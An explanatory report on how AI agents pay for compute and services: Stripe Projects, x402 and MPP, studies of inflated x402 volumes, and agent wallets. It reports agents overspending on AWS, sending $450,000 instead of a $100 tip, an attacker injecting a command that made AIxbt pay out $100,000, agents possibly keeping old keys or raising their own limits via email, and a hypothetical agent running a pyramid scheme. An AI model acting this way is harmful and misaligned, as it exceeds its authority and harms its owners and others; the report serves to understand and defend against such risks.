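One H100 running for a 30-day month would cost $2,844 at Daytona's on-demand rate, more than 28 times the $100 default limit. Even a preemptible RTX 4090 would cost about $410. The limit therefore covers about a day of serious GPU work, but an agent couldn't keep a model running permanently on a Daytona GPU. It could instead buy inference from OpenRouter, a catalogue member that sells access to many companies' models. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a very active agent, $100 would last 32 hours.

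### Cutting an agent off

Stopping the payments may not stop the agent, because it also has accounts, keys and running software. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that want to build the service into their own products, explains what each step does.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the payment token | New payments through that token | The account, its keys and software already running |
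| Replace a key | Use of the old key, once the change is complete | The service and its charges |
| Remove a service | The service itself | Keys the provider issued earlier |
| Disconnect the provider from Stripe | Stripe's stored connection | The services and possibly the provider's keys |

Under Stripe's general rules for payment tokens, whoever issued a token can revoke it at any time. Stripe then notifies the seller, who can no longer use the token to take payments. In Stripe Projects, however, the listed billing commands only display or change the payment method and set limits. A developer who needed to stop spending quickly would have to lower the limit and then remove the services one by one.

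When a website's payment token stops working, what happens to the site depends on the hosting company. Stripe describes a spending limit as an authorisation limit and warns platforms not to assume that reaching it will either delete a service or keep it available. A host might suspend the site at once or wait until an invoice goes unpaid. Domain name purchases are harder to undo, because cancelling the token doesn't refund a completed purchase.

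Keys are the more serious unresolved problem. An agent with a valid key can instruct the provider directly, without going through Stripe. A connected provider stays authorised until somebody removes it. When a developer removes a service, Stripe's tool leaves the old keys in files on the developer's computer. An agent that can read those files could keep using the keys if the provider hasn't cancelled them. Replacing a key should solve this, but in the test version of Stripe's interface for platforms, a replacement can remain "pending" with no reliable way to check whether it succeeded.

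The bill can also arrive after the shutdown, as with Daytona, whose charges appear up to 48 hours after the use they cover. Daytona customers have to delete their machines before they cancel, and they still owe for anything the agent used before the cancellation.

### Changes since April

In June 2026, Stripe added several controls, which product lead Banna announced in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Developers can set custom limits for individual providers and see their spending across all of them in one place. They can also keep separate credentials for software in development and the version customers use. Agents use the development credentials by default, so a mistake is less likely to damage a live product. Banna plans further security features for agents that act on their own.

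In November, Stripe opened a private preview of an interface that lets other companies offer the same services to their users. Its rules are stricter than the original tool's. Stripe tells these companies not to let a coding agent call the interface directly, and to get a user's fresh approval before buying a service, replacing a key or raising a spending limit. It also tells them to treat the providers' descriptions as untrusted, to guard against prompt injection. The account owner may have to give a legal name and date of birth and confirm an email address with a one-time code.

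In the preview, a company cannot mark a repeated request as a repeat, so if a purchase times out and the company's software tries again, it could buy the same thing twice. Stripe advises the company to check what happened and ask the user before sending the request again.

### Overspending on cloud accounts

The best-documented case of an agent overspending happened on AWS in May 2026, outside Stripe Projects. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) recounts how an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run mostly on small rented servers. The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 processor cores each, plus supporting services. It then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged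 their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

If the agent spent that money evenly over 24 hours, it used up $100 every 22 minutes. AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be a day old, so the operator could not have counted on an alert to stop the agent in time. However, AWS records new machines within minutes of their creation. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant whose advice InfoQ reports, recommends alerts on those records and a rule that prevents the account from renting expensive types of machine. The rule is the stronger protection because it works even when nobody is monitoring the alerts.

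InfoQ also describes a theft that exploited the same delay. Attackers took access keys from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, and ran up a $14,000 bill for AI models in a day. The agency's chatbot needed only a cheap model, but the keys gave access to every model on AWS's AI service. No AI agent made a mistake in this case, but one with those keys could have spent just as freely.

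Larger companies lose track of AI costs too. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports that Databricks, which sells data and AI software, found its customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in one month. Databricks released the figure while launching a product to control such costs, and the figure covers AI spending in general, not just spending on agents.

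Stripe's limit would have helped the DN42 operator, because a payment that exceeds it fails instead of triggering a late warning. But the limit restricts what a provider can collect through the token, and only indirectly what the agent can use. If a provider bills after use, an agent could run up more than $100 in charges before a payment fails, and the provider's terms would then determine who owes the difference. Prepayment avoids most of this problem. Daytona, for example, has Stripe Projects customers buy credit before they create a machine.

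A spending limit does not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing at a price within the limit. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed that in Cloudflare's launch video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club but the agent registered superseal.cc.

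## Paying for each request with stablecoins: x402

x402 is a protocol for paying for a single web request, such as one search or one page of data, in stablecoins as part of the request itself. An agent using it doesn't need an account with the seller, whereas Stripe Projects requires one at every company the agent buys from, even if software opens it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. The x402 Foundation, an industry body with forty founding members, has managed the protocol since April 2026.

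x402 is named after a response code in HTTP, the rules by which browsers and other programs request things from web servers. Each kind of response has a code, such as 404 for "not found". Code 402, "Payment Required", went unused for decades because nobody had agreed on a way to pay. Cards don't suit very small purchases. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, note that Stripe's standard American charge for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would lose about 29 cents on a one-cent sale.

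### From request to payment

Suppose a service charges one cent to extract the text of a web page. Following Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the text from the service's server.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required" and states its terms: the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC to the seller's address. The agent sends its request again with the signed authorisation attached.
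4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on sellers' behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the terms and the agent's balance.
5. The server does the work.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, or "gas".
7. The server sends the agent the text and a reference to the completed payment.

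The authorisation names the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period in which it is valid. It also contains a one-time number so that the blockchain will accept it only once. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the payer authorises a tenth of a cent and the authorisation lasts 106 seconds. A facilitator cannot raise the amount or redirect the money, because any change invalidates the signature. Cloudflare's x402 documentation explains that the facilitator also never holds the buyer's money.

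Coinbase runs the largest facilitator. It settles mostly on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, and payments take about a second. Coinbase charges the seller nothing for the first 1,000 payments a month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that. It screens the payer and the recipient of every payment against American sanctions lists and refuses suspicious transfers. Circle, which issues USDC, also screens both sides at its own facilitator. These checks give someone other than the agent a chance to stop a payment, but only if the payment goes through one of these facilitators. Anyone can run another facilitator, and a seller can submit payments to the blockchain without one.

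### What the seller learns about the buyer

The seller learns the payer's blockchain address and that whoever controls its key agreed to the payment. It doesn't learn the payer's name, or whether the payer is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. It can see technical details of the request, such as the internet address it came from, and can look up the wallet's earlier transactions on the public blockchain.

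A customer account normally lets a seller store a card, add up usage and send a bill. An x402 seller collects the price of each request as it delivers, so it has nothing to bill later. According to Base's *Pay for services with x402*, any agent with a funded wallet can pay any x402 service without an account, an earlier relationship or human approval.

Someone has to put the first USDC in the agent's wallet, usually after an identity check at an exchange. After that, the agent can buy from many sellers without anyone filling in a form. This is the largest difference from the card tokens used by the shopping systems, which start from an identified cardholder.

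Buyers give up some protection in return. As with any blockchain transfer, nobody can reverse a completed payment, so a dissatisfied buyer depends on the seller for a refund. Coinbase acknowledges that this "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". Its software for buyers can cap each payment, cap the total over a period and restrict payments to named sellers. The caps are optional, and Coinbase offers them only in the TypeScript version. Google has built x402 into AP2, so developers can also combine it with signed mandates.

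### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops a blockchain for payments, published a competing protocol on 18 March 2026, according to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*. Like x402, MPP begins with a 402 response and a second request that carries proof of payment. But it also accepts cards and Lightning, a fast payment network for bitcoin, while x402 handles only blockchain tokens.

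The payment method affects how small a payment can be and how involved a person is. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists minimums of 50 cents for card payments and one cent for stablecoin payments. For smaller charges, MPP has "sessions", in which the agent sets money aside at the start and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller collects the total later. According to Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses*, the company's Link Agent Wallet gets the customer's approval before the agent pays by card. The card version of MPP is therefore closer to delegated shopping, and the stablecoin version is closer to x402.

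MPP's own comparison with x402 recommends MPP for most purposes, but a seller can accept both protocols on one server. x402 is easier for researchers to measure because its payments, unlike card payments through MPP, appear on public blockchains, where anyone can count them.

### 136.7 million payments in 280 days

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether x402's high payment count proves that agents are already buying things on a large scale, as promoters of agent payments have claimed. It counts 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. It also counts 49.5 million payments on the Solana blockchain, worth $9.0 million, using a less exact method.

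Nothing on the blockchain labels a payment as x402. The request and the 402 response take place on the web, and only the USDC transfer reaches the blockchain. The researchers counted a transfer on Base if it used the right kind of signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. Without the facilitator condition, the total value of counted transfers rises from $44.1 million to $772 million, because other businesses use the same kind of authorisation.

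The count is also easy to inflate. Since the facilitator pays the gas, an operator can send money between its own wallets millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in gas, and a second estimate with more samples came to $142,996. Operators also have a motive to inflate the count, because the website x402scan ranks services by number of completed payments and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens point to x402's traffic.

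#### Following the money

Investigators looking for faked trading usually watch for automation, regular timing, identical amounts and groups of wallets with the same funder. These signs help little with x402 because honest buyers show them too. An agent is software and may run all night. A service that charges a tenth of a cent per request gets identical payments from all its customers. Companies that manage wallets for other people's agents commonly fund them from one pool.

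The researchers looked instead at where the money went after the sale. An operator that pays itself has to bring the money back before it can reuse it, while a real seller keeps its income or spends it elsewhere. The researchers mapped how wallets got their money, whom those wallets paid through x402, and where the recipients then sent it. They grouped wallets that shared a funder who funded almost no one else, or whose addresses had the same unlikely pattern of characters. They excluded exchanges from the grouping because an exchange funds many unrelated people.

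They then put each payment into one of three classes:

| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 21.20% | 54.08% ($23.9 million) |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same group, though some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% ($7.4 million) |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% ($12.8 million) |

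Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator that advertises as lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, almost a quarter of all x402 payments on Base, and paid no outside sellers. The recipient took in $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder, so the payments cost the group less than $7,000. The researchers classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remainder left the group.

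Calling a payment "internal" does not imply fraud. A company that manages agents' wallets might use such payments to record what real customers have consumed, and those customers wouldn't appear on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business elsewhere. They argue only that a company's internal bookkeeping shouldn't be counted as purchases by independent buyers.

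#### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Independent spending could be as high as $20.3 million, which is everything except the fictitious class. This maximum is generous because it assumes real customers were behind all the internal payments. Without those payments, it falls to $12.8 million.

The low estimate is $187,861, or about $671 a day. It counts only the unattributed money that went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it leaves out private services that may also have real customers. The true figure could still be lower, because some buyers may be the sellers themselves, using wallets that the researchers couldn't link.

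The maximum is more than a hundred times the minimum, and blockchain data alone can't narrow the range. The researchers tried to learn more about the unattributed payers from their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and statistical models trained on those labels classified 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. The researchers left this result out of their range because honest agents and fake customers behave alike, and the labellers may have shared wrong ideas about how a real agent pays.

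The finding that most payments are not independent purchases is much firmer. Some groups were classified as internal only because of a shared funder. Even if all of those were independent customers, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72.38% of payments by count, compared with 84.98% in the main result.

#### The effect of a small fee

Changes in the counts over time support this interpretation. From October to December 2025, the number of payers on Base fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. A growing market would normally attract more buyers. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging its fee of a tenth of a cent, and payments dropped by roughly 684,000 a day, the largest lasting fall in the period. The fee is trivial for a seller of one-cent searches, but someone making a million payments a day to their own wallets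 would owe $1,000 a day. Some of the largest groups were shutting down around the same time, so the fee may explain only part of the fall.

### Why the totals disagree

Other studies give very different totals, mainly because they cover different periods and blockchains.

| Study | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
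| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| TRM Labs | From May 2025 to about September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

The average payment in the 30-day study was 5.5 cents, compared with 32 cents in the 280-day study. The 30-day period came after the 280-day period, which included the self-payments of late 2025 that added millions of dollars to the total. Jin and colleagues also used a list of 21 facilitators instead of 30, and did not check whether payers and recipients were connected.

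Without that check, their data don't justify calling x402 "an active payment market". They counted 388,051 payments a day, well above the average of 145,500 that Ling and colleagues found for the first half of 2026. The difference could be due to growth or to just two wallets. On 9 June a single payer began sending money to a single recipient, and daily payments jumped by about 395,000. If those two wallets were still active in July, they could account for most of the 30-day total.

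Jin and colleagues also counted 84,314 sellers, meaning addresses that received a payment, but only 16,892 buyers. x402scan tracked 1,853 servers that offered something for sale in May 2026, so most of the 84,314 addresses probably weren't selling anything.

Counts conflict even for the same blockchain. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 138.5 million transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. Yet the totals for the 280-day and 30-day periods already add up to 148 million by early August. The analysts must be using different rules for what counts as an x402 payment.

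The differences are even larger in dollars. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compared three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. The blockchain records showed about $3 million, or $1.6 million after an analyst filtered out self-dealing. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he has little reason to understate the market.

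### What is for sale

Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar, contained 25,163 listings for Base in June 2026. Ling and colleagues traced them to 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. Half of those 624 had earned less than $4 each. Two operators had produced 77% of the listings from templates and earned about $2,234 between them. The researchers sent a test request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, and 474 responded with a working demand for payment.

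A listing in the Bazaar is weak evidence of a business, because Coinbase adds a service automatically after one successful payment, and the seller can make that payment as a test. Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement".

The real goods are mostly digital services that a program can use immediately. Levine's examples include text from web pages at one cent a query from Firecrawl, image generation from Freepik, and business contact details for sales teams. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, broke down identifiable sales on Base by month for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company. In late 2025, much of the money was spent speculating on new cryptocurrency tokens, and one AI analysis service briefly drew many customers. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to one payment contract, a program on the blockchain that receives and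 forwards money. Payments for AI services reappeared in mid-2026, through an intermediary that passes agents' payments on to sellers.

An agent can buy inference this way. MPP lists inference first among the services that accept its protocol, and Coinbase has a suitable pricing method, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller then charges for the tokens the model produced or the computing time it used. Hardly anyone was using this method on Base in June 2026. Only 259 listings offered it, and the addresses behind them had earned at most $1,041 from all their sales. Sellers can also charge a flat price per question, so this figure doesn't cover all sales of inference.

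Fewer sellers offer server time. Browserbase rents out browser sessions, in which an agent controls a web browser on a remote computer. Conway rents whole servers to agents and takes payment through x402. None of the measurements separates spending on servers or inference from other sales, so it is unknown how much compute agents have bought.

### Failures of payment and delivery

In x402, the facilitator checks that the buyer can pay, then the server does the work, and the money moves afterwards. In the meantime, the buyer's balance can change, or the transfer can fail. Card payments have a similar gap, but the bank places a hold on the customer's money until the shop collects it. x402's ordinary fixed-price payments have no such hold.

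Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They drew up eight rules for a safe facilitator, and all 15 broke at least one. They found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Depending on the flaw, a buyer could get goods without paying, an attacker could take a facilitator's money or make it pay excessive network fees, or a customer could pay and receive nothing. The companies, including Coinbase, acknowledged the problems and adopted fixes.

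Besides the faults in facilitators, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in the protocol, in the official software that developers use and in the way sellers set it up. One weakness of the protocol is that the buyer's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the item being bought. Selling inference adds another problem, because many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and the seller has to pay for the computing behind it. The paper proves that no price based only on the visible answer can both treat honest customers fairly and fully protect the seller from customers who trigger a lot of hidden reasoning.

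Developers have run into similar failures in ordinary use. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problem reports from public software projects for agents that use blockchains. Of these, 118 concerned missing security controls and nine concerned payment, including cases where a server delivered work even though the payment had failed, or rejected a valid payment. Coinbase warns that an agent may pay twice if it signs a new payment while an earlier one is still pending. It also withdrew its server support for a method of paying in batches, because a seller could have accepted a payment and never received the money.

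Until a seller fixes a flaw, dishonest buyers may get more inference than they pay for, and honest buyers can lose money. Each loss is small when payments are a few cents, but a program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

### Telling agents from scripts

Even a payment that passes every test for independence may not come from an AI. The blockchain records the two addresses, the amount and the time. A simple script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided it needed the forecast.

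Hodge made the most direct attempt to separate them. Hodge started with the $52.7 million in TRM's count and removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce. That figure may still include some internal payments, since a group such as lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, can easily meet the ten-buyer minimum.

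Hodge then applied two tests for agents. Under the looser test, any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size counted as a possible agent. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the commerce, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer to have bought from more than one seller or joined a public register of agents. Payers who passed it accounted for 0.6% of the commerce, or about $154,000.

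Both tests assume that an agent shops around and so pays different prices. Hodge concedes that they may miss agents that use one service repeatedly. The register is also unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three blockchains and found that only 3% to 15% of entries had a valid description and at least one working service. Most entries were placeholders, so an entry doesn't show that a wallet belongs to an AI.

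Ling and colleagues also found that payers of listed services tended to have busy and quiet hours, while wallets in the fictitious and internal groups paid at nearly the same rate day and night. So people are probably behind much of the genuine demand. They may have asked an agent to do something during their working day, as Levine's sales teams do, or started an ordinary program. Payment timing doesn't help identify an agent that works independently, because such an agent could run all night and look like one of the operators' own wallets.

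The data show that agents were not spending much through x402. Hodge estimates that likely agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That would cover inference for two to five very active agents at $75 a day each.

The low total suggests that few people have given agents money and a reason to spend it this way, but any agent with a funded wallet can already pay any x402 seller that will serve it. These measurements also would not reliably reveal an agent that had begun to pay for its own inference. It might appear as one address that repeatedly sends the same small sum to the same seller, which Hodge's tests would class as a script.

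## Wallets held by agents and who controls the keys

Any agent with a funded wallet can pay through x402, but control over the wallet varies. Coinbase offers wallets that let an agent spend within limits a person sets. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that some people consider the first AI millionaire, had a wallet in 2024, but its creator controlled the keys. In a third arrangement, the key is generated inside sealed hardware, where no person can read it. The blockchain project Secret Network built a small demonstration of this called the Funding Agent.

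| | Coinbase agent wallet | Truth Terminal | Funding Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can move the money | The agent, within limits; the user, after logging in | Andy Ayrey, the bot's creator | The program inside the sealed machine |
| Who can freeze or block it | Coinbase can refuse a transfer; Circle can freeze the USDC | Nobody can freeze the bitcoin | Circle can freeze the USDC; the host can switch off the machine |
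| Who can recover access | The user, through their email account | Ayrey, with a backup of the key | Nobody, unless the developer built in a way |

### Coinbase: a person sets the limits

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in 2026. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*, agents can use them to spend, earn and trade without a person approving each transaction. The user logs in with an emailed one-time code, adds USDC and sets limits. When the agent asks to pay, Coinbase's system checks the transfer against those limits and American sanctions lists before submitting it to the blockchain. The private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure, and the agent never handles it.

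Coinbase's *FAQ* gives the example of a limit of five cents per payment and $5 per session, which allows 100 payments at the maximum. The agent cannot change either limit. But a session limit does not cap the total across sessions, so the most a user can lose is the amount they put into the wallet.

Coinbase describes the wallet as non-custodial because the user, not the company, controls the funds. This claim depends on how Coinbase stores keys. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025) explains that the company's wallets for developers keep each key in an enclave, a sealed environment that isolates a program from everything else on the computer. The enclave generates the key and signs transfers with it, and Coinbase never sees the unencrypted key. Coinbase can still refuse a transfer, which is one of a custodian's usual powers, but by its own account it cannot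 take the money.

Developers can also write rules for these wallets, such as a list of permitted recipients or a maximum amount. The enclave enforces the rules, so a thief who steals the credentials an agent uses to request payments is still bound by them unless those credentials also allow changes to the rules. Coinbase's *CDP Wallets* adds that developers can replace a key, recover one after losing their credentials, or export it. A developer who exports a key has a readable copy of it and could sign transfers with other software that applies none of Coinbase's checks.

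The email login is a weaker point than the enclave. Circle's similar agent wallets also send a login code by email, and Circle warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox, because anyone who reads the code can perform any operation, including changing the spending limits. An agent that sorts its user's email might therefore be able to raise its own limits. The same caution presumably applies to Coinbase's wallets.

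#### The controls of November 2026

In June 2026 Coinbase also let customers connect agents to their ordinary exchange accounts, through a product called Coinbase for Agents. A customer could confine the agent to a separate portfolio or connect their main account. Coinbase promised exact limits on trade size and spending only for later, so it was premature for the company to compare the arrangement to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account".

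In November, Coinbase added controls that let customers set trading limits and choose which products an agent may use (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026). Bulusu (*Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, 2026) describes the controls as "server-enforced", which means that Coinbase's own computers apply them. If a misled agent sends a forbidden order, Coinbase will reject it.

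Customers can also choose to approve each trade themselves. Coinbase's trading plugin for ChatGPT requires eligible American customers to approve every order, while a separate connection allows trades without individual approval, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin*. When trades don't need approval, a limit on the size of each one doesn't prevent a long series of bad trades. An agent could repeatedly buy high and sell low, paying a fee each time, without ever exceeding the limit. A separate portfolio at least keeps such losses from affecting the customer's other holdings.

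Coinbase has more power over an exchange account than over an agentic wallet. It holds the account's assets itself, can freeze the whole account, and applies its usual transaction monitoring to the agent's payments.

### Truth Terminal: a rich bot without the keys

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal in 2024 to post on the social network X. It is a version of the Llama 70b language model that Ayrey trained further on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), a BBC article, reports that Truth Terminal made millions in cryptocurrency, wrote the gospel of its own pseudo-religion and now "wants legal rights". Ayrey says that it "claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things".

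The money came from gifts, the first from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had started chatting with the bot on X. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot had asked in its posts for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it became less able to earn. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and asked for a bitcoin address. On 9 July 2024 he sent about $50,000 to a wallet the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the payment a grant to the bot. Helm, reporting for the technology publication The Information, describes it as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project.

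The larger gifts came from cryptocurrency traders. In October 2024 an anonymous developer created GOAT, a memecoin inspired by the bot's posts. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies whose value depends on a joke or trend. Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, the price rose sharply, and holders sent some of their coins to the bot's wallet. The Daily Dot valued the wallet at just under $500,000 that month, when all GOAT coins together were worth more than $250 million, and suggested that a viral claim about the bot's fortune had confused the two figures. Using a later price, IQ.wiki valued the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT at more than $832,000 and all GOAT coins at over $400 million, which puts the bot's share at about 0.2%.

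Supporters of other memecoins sent theirs too, hoping for a mention. index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* puts the wallet's later value at around $40 million, of which GOAT made up only about $1.5 million. It dates that figure to April 2024, which must be wrong because Andreessen's gift came later. The total also overstates what the wallet could have bought, because few people want to buy an obscure memecoin and selling a large amount would have pushed the price down.

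#### What the bot decided

Truth Terminal's main contribution to GOAT was promoting the coin. It did not create GOAT or send itself any money. Blockworks called the promotion an "apparently independent choice", but other reports suggest it was less independent. According to index.vn, a user on X had encouraged the bot to discuss the coin. Protos reports that Ayrey admitted the bot operates semi-autonomously and often relies on human discretion.

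In an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says that the model produces several possible continuations of a text, and that he selects among them and has the model continue from there. Ayrey therefore had a part in the bot's output as well as its finances. The published accounts don't show how much of the GOAT campaign came from the model and how much from his selections.

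#### Who could spend the money

IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey wrote that the wallet "is managed by me and will be transferred to a legal entity". Ayrey compared the arrangement to the "trust fund of a child star" and discussed spending proposals with the bot. The bot asked for $1 million to make a film and for money to "buy" Marc Andreessen, requests that Ayrey could consider or ignore.

Ayrey was thus the only person known to be able to move the funds. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and donors could not reverse their gifts. If Ayrey had lost the key without a backup, no one could have moved the coins again. dev.ua's *An AI bot from New Zealand became a crypto millionaire*, a summary of the BBC article, reports that Ayrey is setting up a non-profit foundation to secure the bot's autonomy. Unlike a bot, a foundation can own property, but people would have to run it, so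 the keys would pass from Ayrey to an organisation rather than to the bot.

A person who holds the keys is a safeguard only if they are willing to refuse the agent's requests. Ayrey told CIP that Truth Terminal had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". An agent with a sympathetic keyholder may get much of what it asks for without signing any transfers itself.

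### Keys sealed in hardware

Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes the Funding Agent, a chatbot that runs on a virtual machine, a rented share of a larger computer. The machine runs inside a trusted execution environment, the same general type of sealed hardware that Coinbase uses. The processor encrypts the data and prevents outsiders, including the computer's operator, from reading it. The agent's wallet key is created inside this environment and never leaves it.

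The agent tells the people who chat with it that the conversation uses compute and invites them to send USDC. When its prepaid compute runs low, it transfers USDC from the wallet to its account for the virtual machine, without anyone scheduling or approving the payment. Autonomys, which sells the storage where the agent keeps its conversations, presents the project as a proof of concept. The company gives no figures for how much the agent has received or how long the donations have kept it running.

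When sealed hardware holds a wallet's key, control of the money depends on whose instructions the program inside accepts and who can replace that program. Coinbase's enclave and the Funding Agent's machine both hide the key from everyone, but a Coinbase developer can log in and order a payment, while in Autonomys' description the Funding Agent has no such login. A developer who cannot read the key could still write a rule into the program that returns the money to a certain address after a month without activity.

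According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining the two technologies, this type of hardware can certify that a particular program produced a particular output. This lets an outsider check that the operator hasn't secretly substituted another program. Without that check, donors would have to trust the developer not to take the money. However, the money is protected only if the program does what its designers intended. If somebody tricks the agent into sending its money away, the program will sign the transfer even though the hardware still protects the key.

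Recovery is also harder than with a person's wallet. The Funding Agent stores its conversations outside the machine, so a replacement can read them and continue where the old one stopped, but Autonomys does not explain how the replacement would get the old wallet's key. If the machine failed and no other sealed hardware held a copy of the key, the replacement could not spend the donations in that wallet.

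### A $100 tip that became $450,000

Agents have already lost large sums. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody $100 in the cryptocurrency SOL and instead sent tokens worth $450,000 at market price. A quick sale of the tokens would have raised less than that, but the transfer was final. Marino and Juels describe the case in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a 2025 position paper that they later updated with incidents from 2026.

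A bank might have questioned a payment that large, and could perhaps have recalled it. A blockchain's computers check only that the signature is valid and that the address has enough funds, so protection against such a mistake has to act before the wallet signs. Even a limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped this one, if software outside the model had enforced it. A list of permitted recipients would have been less practical for an agent that tips strangers.

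Marino and Juels also describe an attack on AIxbt, an agent that owned ether, a cryptocurrency. An attacker got a command into the system that made it send them $100,000 worth of ether. AIxbt's owner needed the same protection as Lobstar Wilde's owner, because a wallet that signs automatically will carry out bad instructions as well as good ones.

### Three kinds of harm from access to cryptocurrency

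Marino and Juels go on from such incidents to argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They are also concerned about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out funds by themselves. They imagine an operator telling an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent then setting up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

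They call the first kind of harm "autonomy". It follows from two properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government can stop a payment, and immutability means that nobody can change or reverse what the blockchain has recorded. In the example, the pyramid scheme would still operate if the authorities shut the agent down, because the contract no longer needs the agent. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a contract that keeps running without its creator is a different problem from a wallet, and an agent with only a bank card cannot make such a contract.

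The second harm, "anonymity", comes from using addresses instead of names. Investigators who found the pyramid scheme might not be able to trace it to the agent or find out how many other agents run similar schemes. The research on x402 partly supports this, since analysts could link many wallets to each other but could not reliably tell agents from scripts.

The third, "automaticity", comes from what Marino and Juels call trustless transactions. A smart contract pays as soon as somebody meets its conditions, so a supplier can work for an unknown buyer without fearing nonpayment. An agent could post a reward for a crime and attract people who wouldn't otherwise trust it. But the contract has to be able to check the work, which is much easier for a stolen password, which a program can test, than for a physical event, which an outside source has to report.

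Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by AI agents. They reply that agents can operate at scale, make mistakes, pursue goals nobody intended and develop dangerous abilities. These traits could make the harms more frequent or severe, but they do less to show that the harms are new in kind, because a human fraudster can also publish a contract that nobody can delete.

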